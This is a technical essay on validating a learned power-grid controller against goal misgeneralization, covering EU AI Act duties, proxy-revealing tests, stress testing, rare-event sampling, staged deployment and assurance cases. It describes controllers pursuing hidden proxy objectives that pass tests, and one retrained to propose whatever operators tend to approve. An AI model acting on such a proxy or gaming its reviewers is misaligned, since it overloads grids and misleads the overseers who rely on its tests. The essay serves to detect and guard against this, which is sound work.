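The loss of one parallel circuit is clearly foreseeable, since the N-1 rule obliges operators to plan for it. A regulator could also argue that goal misgeneralization has been a known risk since researchers demonstrated it in 2022. But a provider can choose a threshold too low to reveal the problem. Suppose the circuit is out for eight hours a year and test cases follow the same proportions. A controller that fails throughout those eight hours would still succeed in 99.91% of cases and meet a 99.9% threshold.

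Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice unexpected behaviour, resist automation bias, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. In the two-path example, halting the controller after it has restored the 950/550 split would leave the transformer at its current setting and the surviving circuit overloaded, so the provider would need a stopping procedure that also cuts the transfer.

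Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a system to be appropriately accurate and robust, and its provider must declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its environment. Read naturally, this requirement covers a tripped circuit, which is a fault in the controller's environment. The article suggests backup and fail-safe plans for achieving robustness. Here the backup would have to be a separate procedure for cutting the transfer, not a copy of the controller.

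For systems that keep learning in service, Article 15 also requires providers to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This could apply to a controller that retrains on records of its own decisions. The requirement wouldn't help with a controller that learned a proxy objective before installation and no longer updates.

Article 10, on data, could also help because it requires providers to identify relevant gaps in their data. An outage that never occurred in training is a gap in the ordinary sense of the word. But the article is written for data sets and doesn't explain how to look for gaps in a simulator.

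The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system includes systems with "implicit objectives", and recital 12 notes that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. However, Articles 9, 14 and 15 don't create a separate duty to find out which objective a system has learned.

### The same network as controller and adviser

On the most likely reading of the draft guidelines, the two-path network is high-risk if an EU grid operator lets it adjust the transformer automatically, but not if it only proposes settings for a human operator to approve.

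| Requirement | Evidence for the automatic controller | Evidence for the advisory tool | Would it reveal the proxy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC white paper: final human input | Operators can arm, limit and stop it | Operators approve each setting | Only if they check the loading on the parallel path |
| Article 9: risk management | Risk analysis and tests against preset thresholds | None required | Yes, if a test removes a circuit and scores both paths |
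| Article 14: human oversight | Operators can detect problems and bring the grid to a safe state | None required | Only if they notice the problem in time |
| Article 15: robustness | Declared accuracy and resilience to faults | None required | Yes, if the faults include line outages and the test scores both paths |

NERC only advises producing the evidence in its row, so neither owner would have to produce it. The other rows depend heavily on how the provider designs its tests, because a test that checks only the corridor would not detect the proxy.

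Treating the two versions differently is hard to defend for this failure. Both networks choose the 950/550 split after the outage, and in the advisory case the only protection is an operator who has a few minutes to reject it. The user study at TenneT never gave operators a bad proposal, so it can't show that they would reject one. An advisory tool deserves lighter rules if its owner can show that operators catch its mistakes, but the draft guidelines grant the exemption without requiring that evidence.

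Even for the automatic version, Article 43 of the EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems for critical infrastructure assess their own compliance without an independent body. A transmission operator that trained its own controller would be reviewing its own work. PRC-012-2 is stronger on this point because it requires outside approval.

Much will therefore depend on the harmonised standards that European standards bodies are preparing. Under Article 40, once the EU has published a standard's reference, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A standard could require separate results for each class of outage, including some left out of training, with a score based on the limits of the whole grid. That would catch the two-path controller even if its engineers did not know about proxy objectives.

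## A validation plan worked through for one controller

Until such a standard exists, an operator that wants to put the two-path controller into service has to write its own validation plan. The plan proposed below combines existing practices from grid protection, aviation and machine-learning research. No regulator has endorsed it, and its thresholds are only illustrative. The controller can shift power with the transformer or pay for redispatch. It trained only on days when every circuit was in service, the ratings never changed and power flowed towards the city.

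### The objective and three rivals

The engineers first write the intended objective as a ranked list, so that the higher item wins whenever two of them conflict:

1. Keep every path within its rating at the time. After a circuit outage, leave at least 100 MW free on the surviving parallel circuit.
2. Disconnect customers only if nothing else can achieve this.
3. Hold enough fast reserve to achieve it again after the loss of a parallel circuit.
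4. Spend as little as possible on redispatch.
5. Move the transformer as little as possible.

The operator wants the transfer cut to 1,200 MW after the outage, not just to 1,300 MW, because of the 100 MW margin. The list omits the loss of the corridor itself, which the engineers assign to a conventional special protection scheme that trips generation.

Each of the three obvious proxies covers only part of this list. "Corridor only" keeps the corridor below 1,000 MW. "Lowest cost" reduces overloads as far as the transformer can and never pays for redispatch. "Fewest switchings" keeps every path within its rating but moves the transformer at most once a day, paying for redispatch if that isn't enough. On every training day a single transformer move was enough, so all three proxies led to the same actions as the intended objective.

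The list itself may contain a mistake, which would spoil every later step. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes earlier work by He and Dragan on this problem. A person writes a reward, a program looks for an edge case in which following it goes wrong, and the person revises the reward. If the engineers had forgotten the second item, such a program might find a case where the cheapest way to satisfy the others is to disconnect part of the city.

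The engineers found the three rivals by reading their own list, so they would probably not think of a proxy based on something the list doesn't mention, such as the time of day. If the transfer always peaked at 8 a.m. in training, the controller may have learned to move the transformer at 8 a.m.

### Five distinguishing tests

The engineers then look for grid states in which the objectives would lead to different actions. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the flows on the corridor and the parallel path in megawatts. The transformer starts at neutral in every test except the fourth, where the controller has already used it that morning to produce a 950/450 split.

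| Grid state | Intended objective | Corridor only | Lowest cost | Fewest switchings | Result that rejects a proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One parallel circuit out, 1,500 MW | Cut to 1,200 MW: 1,000/200 | No cut: 950/550 | No cut: 1,154/346 | As intended | A cut to 1,200 MW rejects corridor only and lowest cost |
| 2. Parallel path's rating lowered to 500 MW, 1,480 MW | 990/490 | 950/530 | As intended | As intended | A parallel flow within 500 MW rejects corridor only |
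| 3. Transformer out of service, 1,500 MW | Cut to 1,360 MW: 997/363 | As intended | No cut: 1,100/400 | As intended | A cut rejects lowest cost |
| 4. Transfer rises from 1,400 to 1,540 MW during the day | Second transformer move: 950/590 | As intended | As intended | Cut to 1,468 MW: 1,000/468 | A second move without a cut rejects fewest switchings |
| 5. Everything in service, 1,200 MW | No action: 880/320 | As intended | As intended | As intended | Any action rejects all four objectives |

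The second test changes only a rating, so a controller without ratings among its inputs, like the one in Jiangsu, can't pass it reliably. The fifth test can't distinguish between the four objectives, but it can reveal one that nobody listed, because a controller that acts when there is nothing to fix must be responding to something else.

Some theory supports using several different states. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an observer can't pin down an agent's reward by watching it in one fixed environment. An observer who can freely change how the environment responds to actions needs only a small, logarithmic number of experiments to learn as much about the reward as is possible in principle. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), two suitably different environments are typically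 enough. An engineer with a simulator is well placed to use these results, because removing a circuit changes how the grid responds to every action.

However, both results assume that the agent pursues a single reward more or less optimally, and a trained network may not. The maze network that went to the cheese 71.4% of the time would pass any one test more often than not. Running nine independent variations of each test would expose such a controller with 95% probability, and exposing one that behaves correctly 90% of the time with the same probability would take 29. The engineers can produce variations by changing the transfer, the time of day and the pattern of generation.

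Power flows towards the city in all five tests, so they can't detect a proxy that fails only when the flow reverses. Suppose the controller has learned to apply its usual 150 MW shift whenever the total flow is high. If the city's solar panels one day send 1,500 MW out of the city, the corridor carries 1,100 MW of it, and the usual shift raises that to 1,250 MW. Engineers should therefore list what stays the same across their tests as well as what stayed the same in training.

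### Searching for the likeliest failure

Unlike a distinguishing test, which starts from a suspected proxy, a search needs only a definition of failure, so it can find failures whose cause nobody suspected. For this controller, a failure might be a path staying above its current rating for longer than its emergency rating allows.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a way to find the most likely route to a failure. A second learning program plays against the controller in the simulator. At each step it chooses a disturbance, such as a rise in demand or a line trip, and receives the reward

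$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure,}\\[4pt] -d & \text{if the run ends without one,}\\[4pt] \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every earlier step.}\end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a bonus for finding a failure. The miss distance $d$ measures how close the run came to a failure, which shows whether the program's search is getting closer. On the grid, $d$ could be the smallest margin left on any path during the run. The last line uses the probability $p$ of disturbance $x$ in state $s$. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that end in failure, the most probable one scores highest. If a circuit trip has a probability of one in 100,000 at each step, a failure that needs one trip lowers the score by about 11.5 points, and a failure that needs two lowers it by about 23.

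The program doesn't need access to the controller's weights. In one version it doesn't observe the simulator's state either, and only chooses the random seeds that generate the disturbances. Engineers can replay the same seeds to reproduce a failure exactly.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, now the standard for avoiding collisions between aircraft. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. In a comparison with equal computing time, ordinary random simulation found none. In some of the three-aircraft failures, every aircraft received the same instruction because the system coordinated them only in pairs. The developers already knew about this weakness, so it was evidently real. When the search found nothing, though,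 Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the situation was safe or the search had missed a failure.

A grid engineer would have to adapt the method in two ways. The miss distance must cover every path, because a search that measured only the corridor's margin would count the 950/550 split after the outage as safe. The reward also treats all failures alike, so once the program has found a likely but minor overload, it spends the rest of the search looking for likelier ways to produce that overload. Separate searches for overloads above 110%, 130% and 150% would keep the program from missing a severe overload because it had found a minor one.

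Some failures are also unavoidable. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) tested a learned grid controller against an opponent so harsh that the grid often failed in a single step. Operators learn little about the controller from such failures. An extension by Lee and colleagues runs two systems in parallel and rewards the search when the first fails and the second doesn't. If the second system is optimisation software that calculates a good response to each disturbance, the search will favour failures that the controller could have avoided, which is close to searching for high regret.

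The search would still miss a proxy that does harm without causing an overload. For example, a controller that slowly uses up its fast reserve never "fails" under the definition above. The engineers therefore need a separate search for each item on their ranked list, and none of these searches will detect harm that isn't on the list.

### Measuring how rare the failures are

Stress testing finds examples of failure, but an operator also needs to know how often the controller would fail. Importance sampling estimates this by simulating rare conditions more often than they occur, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling.

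Suppose the circuit outage occurs in one real episode in 1,000. The engineers simulate 5,000 episodes with the outage and 5,000 without, and the controller fails in 40 of those with the outage and none of the others. The failure rate during outages is then about 0.8%, and the overall rate is 0.001 × 0.008, or eight in a million. If the engineers had simulated 10,000 episodes with outages as rare as they are in reality, only about ten would have included the outage, and they would most likely have recorded no failures.

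Owen, Maximov and Chertkov (2017), in *Importance sampling the union of rare events*, applied a more refined version to a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 buses. A failure meant breaking at least one of 5,772 limits on the difference in voltage angle between connected buses. Their method works in these steps:

1. Calculate the probability $P_j$ of breaking each limit on its own, and add these up to get $\bar\mu$.
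2. Pick one limit at random, with a chance proportional to its $P_j$.
3. Draw a random grid state in which that limit is broken.
4. Count how many limits, $S$, are broken in that state.
5. Repeat $n$ times, and estimate the probability of failure as $\bar\mu$ multiplied by the average of $1/S$.

The last step is necessary because $\bar\mu$ counts a state twice if it breaks two limits. For example, if the probability of breaking one limit is three in a million and the probability of breaking the other is one in a million, $\bar\mu$ is four in a million. If a tenth of the sampled states break both limits, the average of $1/S$ is 0.95 and the estimate is 3.8 in a million. Every sampled state breaks at least one limit, so every sample contributes to the estimate.

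With the loosest limits, Owen and colleagues estimated a probability of $3.7\times10^{-23}$ from only 10,000 samples, with a standard error of 0.24%. No real grid is that safe, but their model varies only generation and demand, which follow a bell curve, and its lines never trip. The small standard error shows that the method calculates the probability precisely for this model, but it isn't evidence that the model is right.

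The method also relies on a simple formula for each limit. Engineers don't have one for a neural network's mistakes, so they would have to find the dangerous region by trial. In the cross-entropy method, they simulate a batch of states, see which came closest to failure, shift the sampling towards those and repeat. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) explains how to start from the most probable failure, known as an instanton. Chertkov, Pan and Stepanov calculated instantons for Guam's grid and a standard test grid in *Predicting Failures in Power Grids* (2010). They found that in a healthy grid the most likely failures come from changes in demand at only a few buses, which gives engineers a manageable list of places to look.

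An instanton search can find only one kind of failure and miss others. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) samples many possible failures instead of optimising for one, then adjusts the design to prevent them. In simulations that included power grid control, it predicted failures better than earlier adversarial methods. But if the samples miss the region where an unlisted proxy does damage, importance sampling will badly underestimate the failure rate and may still report a small error margin.

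### What 300,000 clean trials prove

Suppose the search finds nothing more and the engineers want a final figure for the failure rate. If the controller fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So $n$ trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the engineers need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

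Whether a failure rate of one in 100,000 is good enough depends on what counts as a trial. If each five-minute decision is a trial, that rate allows about one failure a year. If each trial is a response to a circuit trip that happens twice a year, it allows one failure in 50,000 years.

The bound also holds only for the mix of conditions in the sample. If the circuit is out for eight hours a year and the trials follow the same proportions, about 274 of the 300,000 include the outage. If the controller passes all of those, we can conclude only that its failure rate during the outage is below about 1.1%. Another 3,000 outage trials without a failure would lower that bound to about 0.1%, so it makes more sense to set a separate target for each type of outage than to add trials to the general pool.

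Pairs of outages are a bigger problem. A grid with 5,000 elements has about 12.5 million possible pairs. If only one of them makes the controller fail, a random sample of 300,000 different pairs has a 2.4% chance of including it. Engineers could simulate every pair once. At one second per run, 1,000 processors would finish in about three and a half hours. But that covers only one pattern of generation and demand, and running 300,000 trials for each pair would take the same processors nearly 119 years. The engineers therefore have to choose which pairs to test more, for instance those where two lines share towers or where the first outage pushes another element close to its limit.

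Repeated attempts also weaken the result. A controller with a true failure rate of one in 100,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 trials without a failure. If the developers submit 20 such versions, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. The operator should therefore count every attempt and run more trials on later versions, with fresh test cases each time.

None of this arithmetic covers conditions that the sample leaves out. A controller that always fails when the flow reverses can still pass every trial if no trial reverses the flow.

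### From shadow operation to limited authority

After the hardware-in-the-loop and site tests that any protection scheme needs, the controller goes into the control room. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) recommends introducing AI tools in control rooms incrementally, so that operators can learn to use them and develop trust. This also lets engineers collect evidence about the controller before its mistakes can do much damage.

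| Stage | What the controller may do | Condition for advancing | Reason to go back a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Nothing; software records its choices | A full year, no failed test on live data, and an explanation for every large disagreement with the operators | – |
| Advice | Propose actions for approval | Operators reject all of 60 planted bad proposals | A harmful proposal that the engineers can't reproduce in the simulator |
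| Limited authority | Act alone in tested states, within caps and an action check | Wider caps only after a new review | A harmful action, a failed retest or a run of unexplained vetoes |

Shadow operation tests the measurements, communication links and grid model well, but it is a weak test of the objective because the grid seldom enters the states that matter. If a parallel circuit trips twice in the year and the controller chooses well both times, its true failure rate in that situation could still be as high as 78%.

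Engineers can get many more distinguishing tests from the same year by simulating outages. Every five minutes, they copy the live state into the simulator, remove a circuit and record how the controller responds. This produces 105,120 distinguishing tests a year with real patterns of generation and demand, but far fewer are independent because the grid changes little in five minutes. If each day counts as one independent test, a year without failures bounds the failure rate at about 0.8%.

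Shadow operation also doesn't test how the controller's decisions add up over time, because each new grid state follows from what the operators did. If the controller would have used up the reserve over six hours, the records won't show it. The engineers should also run long simulations that start from recorded mornings and let the controller act for the rest of the day.

This is also a good time to test the controller with faulty data. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, disturb the measurements that a grid controller receives without changing the simulated grid itself. Their random version sets a reading to zero in a fifth of cases and otherwise multiplies it by a random factor. The disturbance lasts half an hour on average. They measure how often the controller's action changes, how much reward it loses and how well it recovers.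 Low sensitivity to bad data is desirable, but it doesn't show that the controller has the right objective. The corridor-only controller ignores the parallel path, so errors in that path's measurements wouldn't affect it.

The advice stage also needs to test how reliably operators reject bad proposals. If they reject all 60 planted ones, they probably miss fewer than 5% of such proposals. In the limited-authority stage, the controller acts alone but can move at most 50 MW to the parallel path when a circuit is out, and the action check covers both paths and the reserve.

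Withdrawing the controller must also be safe. With the transformer at neutral and a transfer of at most 1,200 MW, losing a parallel circuit leaves a 1,000/200 MW split that needs no response. The operator could fall back on the 1,200 MW limit whenever the controller is unavailable.

The stages could also create a new proxy. If the developers retrain the controller on records from the advice stage, it may learn to propose whatever operators tend to approve. Its proposals would seem to improve steadily until a case arose in which the operators were wrong.

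### Recognising an unfamiliar grid

A controller with limited authority should hand over control when the grid leaves the conditions in which engineers have tested the controller. The controller's own neural network may not recognise this in time. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested agents that could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations in CoinRun, a video game where the goal is to reach a coin. Asking for help consistently improved the results, but detectors that relied on the agent's internal state triggered requests only after the agent had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all.

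The two-path controller could have the same weakness. If it has learned to ignore the parallel path, its internal state may barely change when a parallel circuit trips. The detector should therefore be a separate program with its own list of tested conditions.

The detector also needs the right inputs. Suppose the largest transfer in training was 1,550 MW, so the corridor never carried more than 1,137 MW. A detector that checks only flows would flag the 1,250 MW on the corridor right after the outage. But once the controller had restored the 950/550 split, both flows would look normal and the alarm would stop, even though the surviving circuit was still heavily overloaded. A detector that also reads breaker positions and current ratings would keep the alarm on.

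A detector set cautiously enough to go off in 1% of decisions would interrupt the operators about three times a day, and they might start to ignore it. The engineers can simulate known outages to measure how many the detector misses at each setting. An unlisted proxy could still depend on something the detector doesn't measure, such as which power stations are supplying the transfer.

### Retesting after a change

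NERC's standard requires a new review after a change in logic or redundancy, or after a hardware replacement that isn't like for like. The operator should also retest a learned controller after every retraining and whenever a new line or power station changes the power flows, without waiting for the five-year evaluation. The S Line scheme showed that a new purpose also calls for a retest.

After retraining, the engineers rerun the five tests with fresh variations and compare the new version with the old one. The extension of adaptive stress testing that runs two systems side by side is well suited to this comparison because it looks for disturbances in which only the new version fails. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS. Across 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 failures of ACAS X that TCAS avoided, and 39 failures of TCAS that ACAS X avoided. ACAS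 X was much safer overall but had new weaknesses, some because it alerts pilots later to avoid unnecessary warnings. A retrained grid controller could likewise perform better on average and still fail in an outage that the old version handled.

If both versions have the same unlisted proxy, they fail together, and the search that compares them won't flag the failure.

### Assembling the assurance case

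The operator can now organise all this evidence into an assurance case, also called a safety case, which is an argument that a reviewer can challenge. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), from the University of York, adopts a definition that requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. AMLAS has six stages, from setting the scope to deployment, and produces 34 pieces of evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an automatic braking system for pedestrians, and a grid operator could use the paper as a model for its first attempt.

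*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, which has no fixed data set to inspect. The developers write a training plan and a plan for their own tests. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers don't see. After deployment, a log records the sequence of states around each failure, since a single bad action may not explain it.

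The process is demonstrated on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal in at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle in at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

| Test | Reached the goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verifiers' 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
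| Verifiers' 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three requirements in the random trials but missed two of them in the targeted trials, which is a good argument for having a separate team run its own tests. However, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because 57.6% in 250 trials isn't clearly different from 60%, and 60.2% in 1,000 trials doesn't establish that the true rate is above 60%. An average of 15.94 steps in unsafe zones also doesn't show that every mission stayed below 20.

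The published formulas contain mistakes. As printed, the reward subtracts a negative penalty, so the vehicle gains 10 points for a collision. The formal requirements have two labels swapped, so taken literally they require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions. These are probably misprints, because the trained vehicle mostly avoided the obstacle. But a proof that a controller meets a requirement with swapped labels would be worthless, so a grid operator's verification team should work through a few cases by hand, using the installed code.

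International standards are less specific so far. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, to control equipment that conventional safety functions protect, and as a tool for designing safety functions. The two-path controller with a conventional action check belongs to the second group, where much of the argument can rest on the check. BSI, the British standards body, describes much the same three uses for the successor series, TS 22440. The part with worked examples, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

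The main claim for the two-path controller might be that, in tested conditions with transfers of up to 1,500 MW towards the city, the controller and its action check bring every path back within its current rating after the loss of a parallel circuit. Narrower claims sit under this one, each with its evidence and the finding that would defeat it. For example, the claim that the controller doesn't follow "corridor only" rests on the first two distinguishing tests, and one unexplained 950/550 split during an outage would defeat it.

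Nobody can collect direct evidence that the controller has no unlisted proxy, so the case should state as an assumption that it has none and work out what happens if that is false. For every tested outage, the engineers use the simulator to find the most damaging actions that the caps and the action check allow, and see how far the damage spreads. If those actions could start a cascade, the caps are too loose, however well the controller did in its other tests.
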